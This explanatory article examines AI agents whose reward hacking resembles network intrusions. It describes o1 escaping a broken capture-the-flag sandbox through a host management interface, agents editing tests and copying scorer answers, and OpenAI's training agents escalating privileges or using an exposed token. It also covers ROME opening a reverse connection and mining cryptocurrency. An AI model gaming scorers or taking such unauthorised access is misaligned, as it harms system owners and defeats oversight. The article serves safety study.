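# Reward hacking that looks like a network intrusion

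## Reward hacking and the steps of an intrusion

Reward hacking is when an AI system gets a high score in a way that the people who set the task did not intend. Language models now often work as agents, acting over many steps through tools such as a command line, a browser or a package installer. These tools let an agent read passwords, contact other machines and change settings, so it sometimes gets a good score by using systems that nobody gave it permission to use. A security team that examines the records afterwards will see what looks like a break-in, even if the agent was only trying to get a passing score.

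### The o1 case of September 2024

An early documented case appears in OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, the safety report published in September 2024 for the models o1-preview and o1-mini. To test how well the models could hack, OpenAI gave them more than a hundred capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a secret string, the flag. The tasks came from high-school, college and professional hacking competitions, and each attempt allowed up to 60 rounds of tool use.

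In one attempt, a bug in OpenAI's test infrastructure kept the target, a practice system, from starting. The model, a version of o1-preview without the released model's additional safety training, could not connect. It attributed this to a network fault and searched the network for the target. It found a management interface on the machine that hosted the tests, which was accessible because of a configuration error. Through that interface, the model located the broken target and briefly tried to find out why it would not start. When it could not repair the target, it started a new copy set up to reveal the flag.

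OpenAI called this behaviour "benign" and within the range of system administration and troubleshooting that it expects of a model, but also saw in it "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and access. Here the model could not reach its goal at first, so it took control of the host machine and used that control to reach it. The two comments are compatible, because a system administrator faced with a dead server might well take several of the same steps, though with the owner's permission.

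This happened in one attempt, by a model with weak hacking skills. OpenAI rated the cybersecurity risk of both models as low, and the final o1-preview solved 43% of the high-school tasks, none of the college tasks and 7.3% of the professional ones. OpenAI also wrote that the security of its infrastructure did not depend on the barrier the model had passed. When the full o1 followed in December 2024, OpenAI reported in a new edition of its *o1 System Card* (2024) that it had not observed this reward hacking again on its cybersecurity tasks. It had updated its evaluation method in the meantime, so the result does not by itself show that the newer model was less inclined to take such routes.

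### The parts of a test

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and limits. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes two kinds. An agent harness lets the model act by processing inputs and managing its use of tools. An evaluation harness assigns the tasks, records the steps and adds up the results. According to the guide, anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the model and its agent harness together.

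Most such tests run in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the agent away from other systems. A sandbox can fail to do this, as OpenAI's configuration error shows.

The scorer is the program or model that decides whether an attempt passes. Anthropic calls it a grader, and distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what the agent did, from the outcome, the state at the end. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. If a scorer checks only the outcome, how the agent reached it doesn't affect the score. In a capture-the-flag task the outcome is the flag, so such a scorer passes any correct flag, however the solver got it.

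Scope means the systems and actions the agent is permitted to use for its task. Any action outside it is a boundary crossing, whether or not the agent knows this. Scope is unusually hard to judge in capture-the-flag tasks, because the agent is told to break into a practice system but has no permission to attack the machine that hosts it. Unforeseen solutions are also common in this kind of contest, and they need not be intrusions. OpenAI noted that most of the solutions its two models found were shortcuts the organisers had not anticipated, such as a simple programming trick where the puzzle called for an advanced one.

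The broken target also made the o1 challenge an impossible task, meaning one that the solver cannot complete by the intended route, usually because of a design error. Such tasks are a normal risk in testing. Anthropic advises that if a frontier model fails every one of many trials of a task, the most likely explanation is a broken task rather than an incapable agent.

### Reward hacking without an intrusion

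Most reward hacking involves no other machine. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a function that gives the wrong date in leap years, and the scorer runs a set of tests on the result. Instead of correcting the function, the agent could edit the test to expect the wrong date. Every test would then pass, but the bug would still be there.

Evaluators see this regularly. In late 2025 NIST, the US government's standards institute, collected examples from several evaluators, including METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI systems can do autonomously. METR had seen models modify tests or scoring code and obtain the answers used to check their work.

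*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a case of the latter kind step by step. The agent received a 50-megabyte service log and had to write out the identifiers of the entries that met certain conditions. Doing this honestly took about eight tool calls. In one run, OpenAI's model o3 listed the files in its task folder, found a scorer's file that already contained the right identifiers, and copied them out in two calls. Because an exploit can produce a correct answer, as it did here, Thaman's system records separately whether each run was correct and whether the agent exploited the test. When Thaman removed the scorer's file from the agent's reach, the same agent did the work honestly.

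In the o3 run, the agent began by listing files, as any competent programmer would. The listing became a shortcut only because of how the agent then used it.

Thaman reserves "reward hacking" for exploits of a reward or a measurement, and treats it as a close relative of specification gaming, the broader habit of following the letter of an instruction but not its purpose. Theorists have also defined reward hacking mathematically, but the most useful criterion for reading logs comes from NIST. Its evaluators count a solution as cheating when it goes against the intent of the person who built the test, without trying to settle whether the model understood, or should have understood, that it was breaking a rule. This makes sense for measurement, because a test with a loophole measures the wrong thing whatever the model understood. Calling a solution "reward hacking" in this sense is therefore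 a judgment about how the agent reached it and includes no finding about the agent's purpose.

A scorer can also fail a model that did what the test's designers wanted. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

The term "reward hacking" now covers a wide range of conduct. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies it to the July 2026 intrusion in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The essay describes an agent that disables a failing test as a similar malfunction on a smaller scale.

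### The names that security analysts use

Security analysts describe break-ins with a shared vocabulary, much of it from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the US non-profit MITRE began in 2013. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the catalogue draws mainly on public threat intelligence and incident reports. It sorts behaviour into tactics (an attacker's immediate aims) and techniques (ways of achieving them). MITRE currently lists 15 tactics, five of which recur in accounts of AI agents.

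Reconnaissance means gathering information for use in later operations. MITRE's examples include details of an organisation's infrastructure and staff. MITRE uses "discovery" for the same activity when an intruder is already inside a system and is working out what it contains and what surrounds it. An agent usually starts inside, so the distinction matters little for agents, and "reconnaissance" can cover both.

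Credential access is the theft of account names and passwords. Privilege escalation means gaining more rights on a system than its owner granted. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, explains that intruders can often enter and explore a network with an ordinary account but need higher rights to carry out their plans. They commonly get those rights through weaknesses and configuration errors. Lateral movement means using access to one machine or account to reach others. It doesn't require a technical break-in. MITRE includes the case of an intruder who logs in with legitimate credentials and uses the tools that come with the operating system.

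These steps have no fixed order, and an intrusion need not include all of them. An analyst who saw only the commands from the o1 run would probably label the model's search of the network as discovery and its use of the host's management interface as privilege escalation. OpenAI's account mentions no stolen password, so credential access would be missing.

Each step also has an everyday use:

| What the agent does | How it could help an ordinary task | What a security analyst would call it |
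|---|---|---|
| Lists files and folders | Finding the code that needs repair | Discovery |
| Checks which machines answer on the network | Finding out why a connection fails | Discovery |
| Tries a password it found in a settings file | Opening the database that a program needs | Credential access |
| Obtains administrator rights | Installing a missing software package | Privilege escalation |
| Contacts another machine and logs in | Fetching data or restarting a stalled service | Lateral movement |

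MITRE describes a tactic as the "why" of an action, but this covers only the action's immediate purpose. An intruder steals a password in order to log in, and the name of the tactic does not specify what the login is for. The definitions also assume an attacker. MITRE defines lateral movement as "The adversary is trying to move through your environment." This is reasonable in a catalogue of attacks, but an analyst who files an agent's action under that heading has assumed an adversary without yet establishing that there is one.

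Security staff have the same difficulty with human users. In *Ambiguous Techniques*, Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar (2025) of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense call an ATT&CK technique "ambiguous" if its visible traces are not enough to determine intent. Their example is looking up a machine's network settings, which attackers do during campaigns but which is not malicious in itself. They recommend that defenders consider outside intelligence about threats to their sector, what happened before and after the action, and the details of the action itself: who did it, with what commands, when, and where on the network. In a follow-up, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) set out the minimum records defenders need to detect such techniques with confidence.

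Several of these clues are less useful when the user is an agent. An agent may work at night, under an account that its owner gave it. Feffer and colleagues suggest that several kinds of discovery on one system or by one user begin to form a pattern that points to an adversary, even if each is innocent on its own. An agent trying to find out why a server does not respond will produce the same pattern.

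### Four explanations for one log

Suppose the four entries in a log show an agent listing the files in its folder, reading a password in one of them, using it to log in to a second machine, and copying a file from there. At least four different explanations are consistent with these entries.

It may be reward hacking. The file holds the answers that the scorer uses, and copying it was the shortest way to pass.

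The agent may have made an honest mistake about the scope of its task. The password was in the project folder, the instructions did not mention the second machine, and the agent treated the machine as part of the job. A human contractor with a bunch of keys could make the same mistake about which rooms to enter.

Alternatively, the agent may have obeyed a malicious user who wanted the file and told the agent to get it. In that case, the hostile purpose was the user's.

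The last possibility is that the agent had a hostile goal of its own and took the file to harm the owner or gain some control over the owner's systems.

The four entries contain little of the evidence that would decide between these. An investigator would want the user's instructions, any written statement of scope, the contents of the copied file and a record of what the agent did with it. The chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before and between its actions, can also help. Thaman found an explicit rationale there in 72% of reward-hacking episodes. In one episode, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a machine-learning model, but it made up plausible results and submitted an empty file in place of the trained model. In its chain of thought, the model described this as prioritizing a valid submission in the time available. Such a passage is evidence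 against a hostile goal, but it isn't conclusive, because a model's written reasons may not fully explain its actions.

Repeated trials also provide evidence, because they measure how often a model takes a given kind of action when it could (its propensity), rather than whether it is able to. A tester can run the same task many times, stating the scope more clearly in some runs or removing the answer file in others, and see what changes. The o3 agent worked honestly once the scorer's file was gone, as one would expect of an agent looking for the shortest route. This one comparison proves little about other agents or tasks.

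The four explanations can overlap. An agent that mistakes an answer file for legitimate reference material has made an honest error, but it has also cheated by NIST's criterion. The o1 run could be reward hacking or over-eager troubleshooting, and OpenAI's comment is consistent with both.

The working definition of adversarial intent for these cases is the aim of harming, robbing or defeating a system's owner, rather than using the system as a means to a task. This includes hostile goals but not honest mistakes. When an agent follows a malicious user's order, the intent is the user's. Reward hacking is also excluded, as long as the agent's only goal is a high score.

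It is disputed whether the definition draws the line in the right place. An agent that enters a machine to improve its score, despite every sign that the machine belongs to someone else, disregards the owner even if it doesn't aim to harm them. JupiterOne's *Reward Hacking and Real Attacks*, a security vendor's commentary on the July 2026 intrusion, argues that the distinction between reward hacking and real attacks no longer matters. That is largely true for the owner of a compromised server, at least on the first day, because the owner must cut off the access and replace the passwords whatever the intruder wanted. The distinction matters more to the agent's developer, who has to judge whether the agent would have stopped once it had its answers and whether a better scorer would have prevented the intrusion.

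## Why unauthorised access can serve a harmless goal

A better scorer can prevent some intrusions, but in practice a scorer doesn't measure everything its owner cares about. Researchers in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning where a system learns from numerical rewards, have studied this gap mathematically.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, distinguish the true reward, which reflects what the designer wants, from a proxy reward, which the designer uses in its place. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward it can be expected to collect. Write J₁ for the return under the proxy and J₂ for the return under the true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

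J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such change exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic. A robot that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen earns a true return of 2 and a proxy return of 0. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, the proxy return rises to 1 and the true return falls to 1, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot simply picks a set of rooms and cleans them.

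That safety disappears once the robot is allowed to act at random. Suppose the robot cleans the attic and the kitchen every day, for a daily proxy return of 1 and a true return of 2. If it instead cleaned the attic and the bedroom on a random 60% of days and did nothing on the rest, both returns would average 1.2 a day. This would increase the proxy return but leave the owner worse off.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is almost unavoidable. If the true reward is not constant, only two kinds of proxy are unhackable over the set of all policies, including random ones. One is a constant proxy, which is useless because it gives every policy the same return. The other ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

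The proof is short if a policy may begin with a coin toss. Suppose that a proxy is unhackable and that neither reward is constant. Some policy is then best by both rewards, and another is worst by both. Consider policies that choose between these two by tossing a weighted coin. For any given policy, some weight matches its true return and some weight matches its proxy return. If these weights differed, a coin weighted halfway between them would give a higher return than the given policy under one reward and a lower return under the other, so the proxy would be hackable. The weights must therefore be equal for every policy, which means that the two rewards rank all policies alike. The full theorem also covers policies whose actions cannot depend on an initial toss, and it still holds among only those policies that are close to optimal under the proxy.

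For a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy exists under a mild condition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives the corrected version of this condition, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state.

This strict definition classes a proxy as hackable even if optimisation would hardly ever find the worse policy, and Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition based on results, in which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than a base policy, for example when an automated driver does worse than a typical human one. Whether the o1 run would count under this definition depends on the base policy chosen and on how much the owner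 minds losing control of the host machine.

For an agent with a command line, the owner's permission is like the kitchen in the example, because it matters to the owner but is left out by a scorer that checks only the result. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers who optimise rewards must limit either the available policies or the optimisation. A sandbox tries to limit the policies.

### A choice between three routes

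The theorem proves that a harmful policy exists, but doesn't show when an agent would adopt it. A simple model helps illustrate this, without assuming that a language model carries out any such calculation.

Let a pass be worth 1. The agent can try the intended route, which succeeds with probability p and is therefore worth p. It can try an unauthorised route, which succeeds with probability q and is worth q minus the expected penalty (the chance of incurring a penalty multiplied by its size). Or it can stop and report that it has not finished, which is worth h. The agent takes whichever is worth most. In these three cases nobody penalises the unauthorised route:

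| Situation | Intended route | Unauthorised route | Stopping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task works | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | Intended route |
| The task is impossible and stopping earns nothing | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | Unauthorised route |
| The task is impossible and stopping earns some credit | 0 | 0.02 | 0.1 | Stopping |

When the task can be completed as intended, the agent behaves well, even though nothing discourages it from misbehaving. An evaluator who watched only such tasks would learn little about how it behaves when the intended route is blocked. When the task is impossible, the agent chooses an unauthorised route that fails 98 times in 100, because every alternative earns nothing. A little credit for stopping would change that choice, as would a modest penalty for unauthorised access. For example, a 5% chance of losing a full point reduces the expected score of the unauthorised route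 to 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03, which is worse than giving up.

An agent can also move between these situations during a single task. It may start with a high estimate of p, try the intended route, fail repeatedly and lower the estimate until the unauthorised route looks better. In the o1 run, the model searched the network after a connection failed, which is consistent with this explanation. Experiments with blocked tasks test it more directly.

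The model has no term for permission. A lock or a firewall lowers q, but a rule against using another machine leaves q unchanged. The rule affects the agent's choice only if the objective or the agent's learned values represent it. A scorer could deduct points for breaking the rule, or training could have produced an agent that gives weight to such rules even when no one checks. Training can also make the agent more likely to take an unauthorised route that was rewarded before.

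### Why access helps with so many goals

An unauthorised route can be useful even to an agent whose only task is to correct a date. The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, which OpenAI mentioned in its comment on the o1 run. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI system with harmless goals can still be harmful. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

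Bostrom (2012) defended two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims make an agent more likely to succeed at a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

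Access, information and credentials are intermediate aims that can serve many different goals. Suppose one agent has to repair a program, another has to find a flag, and a third has to compile a sales report. An administrator's password could help all three. It might let the first install a missing package, the second restart a broken target, and the third open the sales database. Each agent could seek the password just to finish its task, without any aim of harming the owner.

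Writers on the subject usually discuss much higher stakes. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a system that turns the whole planet into computing resources to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture. An agent needs far less foresight and power than that to use a password without permission.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates two claims that the thesis combines. The first is that certain things would help an agent reach its goals, and the second is that agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad has many uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, an agent could leave a password alone even if it would be useful.

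Thorstad mainly criticises a much stronger claim, that AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Explaining an ordinary network intrusion doesn't require that claim, but it does require the inference that a system will pursue something because it is useful. His criticism of that inference therefore also applies to a system seeking passwords.

### The theorem on optimal policies

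In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried to prove part of the thesis mathematically. They model the world as a finite Markov decision process, which has finite sets of states and actions, and fixed probabilities that each action will lead from one state to another. The agent always knows which state it is in. A reward function assigns each state a number, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible return.

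They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state s,

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

R is a reward function, V(s) is the best return the agent can get from state s under R, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count relative to present ones. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

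For example, if each state's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

The main theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes that the agent can reach, when only average reward counts. The larger set must contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. Neither set may share states with any outcome outside the two sets that could be uniquely optimal. Under these conditions, ending up in the larger set is optimal for "most" reward functions.

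Turner and colleagues use "most" in a special sense. For any reward function, they consider every way of reassigning its rewards to the states, and at least as many of these reassignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

Suppose an agent can go left to a single final state, or right to a choice of two. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states, and in four of them the 3 is on the right. If going left means shutdown, most of these reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, although none rewards survival as such. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to *Pac-Man*, where avoiding an immediate death is optimal for most reward functions, even if the rewards don't resemble the game's score.

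The argument that an agent will tend to collect credentials is weaker. The theorem is most informative about choices where one option permanently rules out the other, as shutdown does. Reading a password is usually not such a choice, because the agent can still return to the intended route. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, at other agents' expense, when future rewards count almost as much as present ones.

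More power isn't always worth having, either. In one of their examples with random rewards, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and the other to a state with power 2/3, yet the first is optimal only a third of the time. An agent that can finish its task in its own folder has no use for a second machine, however much it could do there. Gaining access can also reduce an agent's options. Thorstad cites an argument by Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humans might close off possibilities, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. On a smaller scale, an agent whose intrusion sets off an alarm may lose the access it already had.

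### From optimal policies to trained models

Language models are not optimal planners. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, that many real tasks are only partly observable, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems would seek power. In one example in their appendix, a state offers an optimal agent more options, but a limited agent has almost no chance of finding the actions that lead to them. Similarly, a management interface gives no useful options to a model that can't work out how to use it.

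Turner and Prasad Tadepalli relaxed the assumption of optimality in a sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They considered decision-making methods ranging from optimal to random and found that many are "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect them towards different outcomes. They argue that this property is enough to produce power-seeking tendencies.

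Another difficulty is that these results count possible goals, but developers do not pick goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that this may be hard. Thorstad objects that we learn little about any particular agent by counting rearranged rewards, because an agent acts on the values it has.

He illustrates the problem with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep, and which it can never leave. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting implies that most reward functions make it optimal to go there. A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then designers would have an easy way to make agents harmless. The defender could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting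 states as much the same. That is plausible, but the defender would then be giving up the counting of states that the conclusion about shutdown depended on.

Turner has since rejected this use of his work. In his 2024 essay on existential risk, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he describes his two papers as "irrelevant counting arguments". He quotes a comparison by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. The overwhelming majority of functions that fit a neural network's training examples fail on new ones. Based on counting alone, we would therefore expect networks to merely memorise, but in practice they generalise because training does not select functions at random.

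Turner also denies that trained systems normally seek reward. He argues that in widely used training methods, reward controls how strongly each update changes the network, which does not imply that the trained system seeks it. In the model with p, q and h, the value of 1 for a pass therefore describes what the scorer rewards, while the trained agent may be acting from habit or trying to finish the task. A habit of trying every available route could still lead it into another machine.

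Several commenters on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* disputed parts of the essay. One argued that systems that search ahead, such as those that play Go, do optimise reward directly. Turner replied that AlphaZero, one such system, was still extremely good without search. Another commenter pointed out that training would strongly reinforce any behaviour that earned high reward by tampering with the reward signal, and that this could produce a model that deliberately pursues reward.

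The essay's scope matters more for command-line agents, because Turner explicitly excluded systems that developers deliberately train to be agentic and autonomous. When a commenter asked about very long training on varied tasks with rewards for outcomes, he agreed that it could be a very bad idea: "You train for agency, you might well get agency". He did not think catastrophe would follow by default. His objections therefore weaken the theorem as a forecast, but they offer little reassurance about agents trained to complete long tasks.

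An agent with a harmless goal may still have learned to respect permission. Thorstad told OpenAI's model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that language models do not treat a stated goal as permission to do whatever would achieve it. It is weaker evidence about agents at work, because rejecting an outrageous plan in conversation is easier than deciding, many steps into a blocked task, whether they are allowed to use a password in a settings file.

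In the choice model, respect for permission works like a penalty on unauthorised access that applies whether or not anyone is watching. If q is 0.02 and stopping is worth nothing, any penalty above 0.02 makes the agent stop. But even a strong respect for permission will not stop an agent that mistakenly believes the access is within its scope.

The theory therefore shows that an agent can take a password without any hostile goal, but it cannot predict how often agents will do so. Predicting the frequency would require realistic values of p, q, h and the penalty for a particular model and task, which no theorem provides.

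## How training rewards agents for probing their environment

How often an agent takes an unauthorised route depends partly on what its training rewarded. Developers train agents on many tasks that a program can score. An agent that passes by searching its environment for the answer usually earns the same score as one that does the work, and each such pass makes the agent more likely to search again.

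### Eight attempts at one task

Training of this kind runs in a cycle. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the cycle used to train an agent called ROME. In the first stage, the rollout, the model writes a command, reads the result and repeats this until its attempt at the task ends. A scorer then gives the whole attempt one number, the reward. Finally, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, and the cycle repeats with the adjusted model.

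The adjustment follows a policy gradient. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, the weights move in the direction

E[R(τ) ∇ log π(τ)].

Here τ is an attempt, R(τ) is its reward, and π(τ) is the probability that the model makes that attempt. ∇ log π(τ) is the direction that makes the attempt more likely, and E is the average over attempts. An attempt is a chain of choices, so log π(τ) is a sum with one term for each choice. The reward multiplies the whole sum, so a high reward pushes up the probability of every choice in the attempt.

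Developers usually compare each attempt with others at the same task. In the version that the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, the model attempts the task several times, and the reward in the formula gives way to the advantage:

A = R − (mean reward of the group).

Steps in an above-average attempt become more likely, in proportion to the advantage, and steps in a below-average attempt become less likely.

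Suppose the model makes eight attempts at an impossible task. Seven score 0. In the eighth, it searches the network, finds a machine that holds the answers, copies them and scores 1. The mean score is 1/8, so the eighth attempt gets an advantage of +7/8 and each of the others gets −1/8.

The +7/8 applies to the search as well as to the copying. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, a widely used method that gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt the same advantage if the reward depends only on the outcome. Copying that particular file doesn't help in other tasks, but looking beyond the task folder when something fails could help in many of them.

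The failed attempts also affect the update. If all eight attempts began by listing the files in the task folder, the net push on that step is zero, because the passing attempt contributes +7/8 and the seven failed ones contribute −1/8 each. If three of the eight searched the network and only one of those three passed, the net push on searching is 7/8 − 2/8 = +5/8. The update favours whatever set the passing attempt apart, even though most of the attempts that searched the network failed.

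When every attempt in a group fails, the scores are equal, so each attempt has an advantage of zero and the task has no effect on the model. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) describes the same effect in groups where every attempt succeeds. If only an unauthorised route works, and it succeeds in 2% of attempts, about 15% of groups of eight will contain at least one success (1 − 0.98⁸). The model learns from the task only in those groups, and it learns to use the unauthorised route.

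The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which magnifies rare successes. According to *Rufus-Air* (2026), a lone success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.75, about 3.9 times that of a success in a group where half the attempts pass. The advantage is the same whether the lone success outscores the failures by 0.1 or by a full point. *Rufus-Air* dropped the division in one stage of training because its rewards were noisy.

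The effect on the group's total update is smaller. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that this update is proportional to the standard deviation σ if the software divides by it, and to σ² if it does not. Other things being equal, a group with one success in eight therefore moves the model 66% as far as an evenly split group when the software divides by σ, and 44% as far when it does not.

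Partial credit for stopping honestly helps, but it doesn't prevent training from reinforcing an unauthorised success once one occurs. Suppose seven attempts report that the task is impossible and earn 0.1 each, while the eighth passes by an unauthorised route and earns 1. The mean reward is 0.2125, so the unauthorised attempt scores 0.79 above the mean and each honest report scores 0.11 below it. Training on this group therefore makes honest reports less likely. Over many groups, the simple mean-based method still favours stopping as long as the unauthorised route works less than one time in ten, because failed attempts at it score below honest reports.

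Some methods give early steps less credit. *Let It Flow* divides an attempt into chunks, each usually ending with a tool call. The attempt earns a reward only if it passes all the tests, and each chunk's share is that reward multiplied by γ^Δ, where γ is at most 1 and Δ is the number of chunks from it to the last one. With γ = 0.9, for example, a search ten chunks before the last one would carry about 35% of the last chunk's weight. Training still encourages searching, but less strongly.

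### Answers left in reach

Developers of coding agents have seen this in practice. A common training task asks the agent to fix a bug in a public software project that the maintainers fixed long ago. Agents look for the official fix, which still exists somewhere.

The agents in *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) took the solution from the project's version history, the record of past changes to the code, or downloaded the finished source code from the internet. An audit in *One to More, More to One* (2026) found both behaviors in pilot runs without restrictions, along with searches of public code-hosting sites. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to write a function but copied it from a leftover build folder, and another case in which the code came from a second copy of the source.

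These shortcuts can be frequent. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that before its developers added defences, agents read the version history at rates of 4.6% to 20.5%, edited test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4%, and downloaded the official repair at a rate of 1.9%.

Most of these cases are far from intrusions, but in each one the agent passed because it searched, and training reinforces behaviour that leads to a pass. Xiaomi's developers warn in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) that training can reinforce such behaviour, raising scores without improving the work. When they had an agent look for exploits in their own training tasks, it found many that they had not observed in training and that their clean-up had missed. A developer who has seen no cheating therefore can't conclude that a task is free of shortcuts.

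### What OpenAI found in its training runs

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion also reviewed how the company had trained the models involved. Some agents in those training runs had gone well beyond reading version histories.

One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with those of its own version. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to where the original was stored, and copied the original into its submission. The submission earned a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour.

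Another agent was told to publish a post on a practice social media site and make its "updated" time show a particular date and hour. The interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment broadly and found that its browser was running with administrator rights. It used these rights to give itself full control of the machine, then changed the time. An analyst would label the search "discovery" and the agent's gaining full control "privilege escalation".

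The library task could be completed honestly, but this was laborious, and exploiting the flaw was a quicker way to get a perfect match. In the timestamp task, the tools provided could not produce the required result. OpenAI writes that models received positive rewards for probing in cases like this one.

OpenAI also found that cheating rose over the training runs that contributed to the intrusion, mostly in the mild form of finding answers on public websites or in version histories. In one of those runs, which helped to produce the model behind most of the intrusion, out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure also became more frequent. OpenAI concedes that it is difficult to separate cheating from acceptable shortcuts in training, because a capable agent should sometimes find a shortcut that nobody had thought of.

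Agents probed especially often when the expected tools or internet access were missing or not working. On 8 May 2026, for example, an agent in training without internet access received a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive. OpenAI had made the task impossible by mistake. After reasoning at length, the agent tried and failed to get out through an internal service that supplied software packages, one of the few tools it could reach. Five days later, another agent, which had some internet access, couldn't find a protein database file it needed. It guessed that the exercise came from Hugging Face and searched there with a user's access token that someone had left exposed online. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but says that unstable infrastructure, subtle configuration errors and the size of its training runs make it hard to guarantee that every task can be solved as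 intended.

The individual cases are good evidence that training rewarded some probing. OpenAI reports that the agents passed and were rewarded for passing, and the policy gradient makes rewarded actions more likely. It is less certain how much of the overall rise this explains. OpenAI reported no comparison run in which the same model trained on the same tasks but earned nothing for probing. An agent that becomes more skilled and persistent during training will find more hidden routes even without rewards for probing, and longer attempts give it more chances to look.

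The measurements can also miss probing that a model never mentions, because OpenAI obtained them by searching back through the models' chains of thought, with methods it had improved once it knew what to look for. If a model wrote more openly about its actions as training went on, probing would appear to increase even if the model's conduct stayed the same. In one run, however, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant while the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. This counts slightly against that explanation, since greater openness alone would probably have raised both.

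All of these reviews are OpenAI's own. The outside investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, covered events from 26 June to 13 July, after the training episodes in May. METR, where Wijk and Cotra work, has since asked for outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such cases and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. With that access, the experts could attempt the missing comparison.

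### Network probing and mining by ROME

Another case, from Alibaba, appears in *Let It Flow*, which was released on 31 December 2025, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*. Most of *Let It Flow* concerns the software behind ROME, an agent for programming and other command-line work, but a short passage on safety describes what happened while the team was generating attempts for training.

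Alibaba's cloud firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach resources on the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. The team then compared the times of the alerts with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the model's logs, the team could see the agent starting the actions that led to the traffic.

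In the instance the team considers most striking, the agent opened a connection from a cloud machine to an outside address that could have given someone remote access to the machine. It also used some of the graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was in any task's instructions or needed to complete a task within the sandbox. The team describes the events as "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning.

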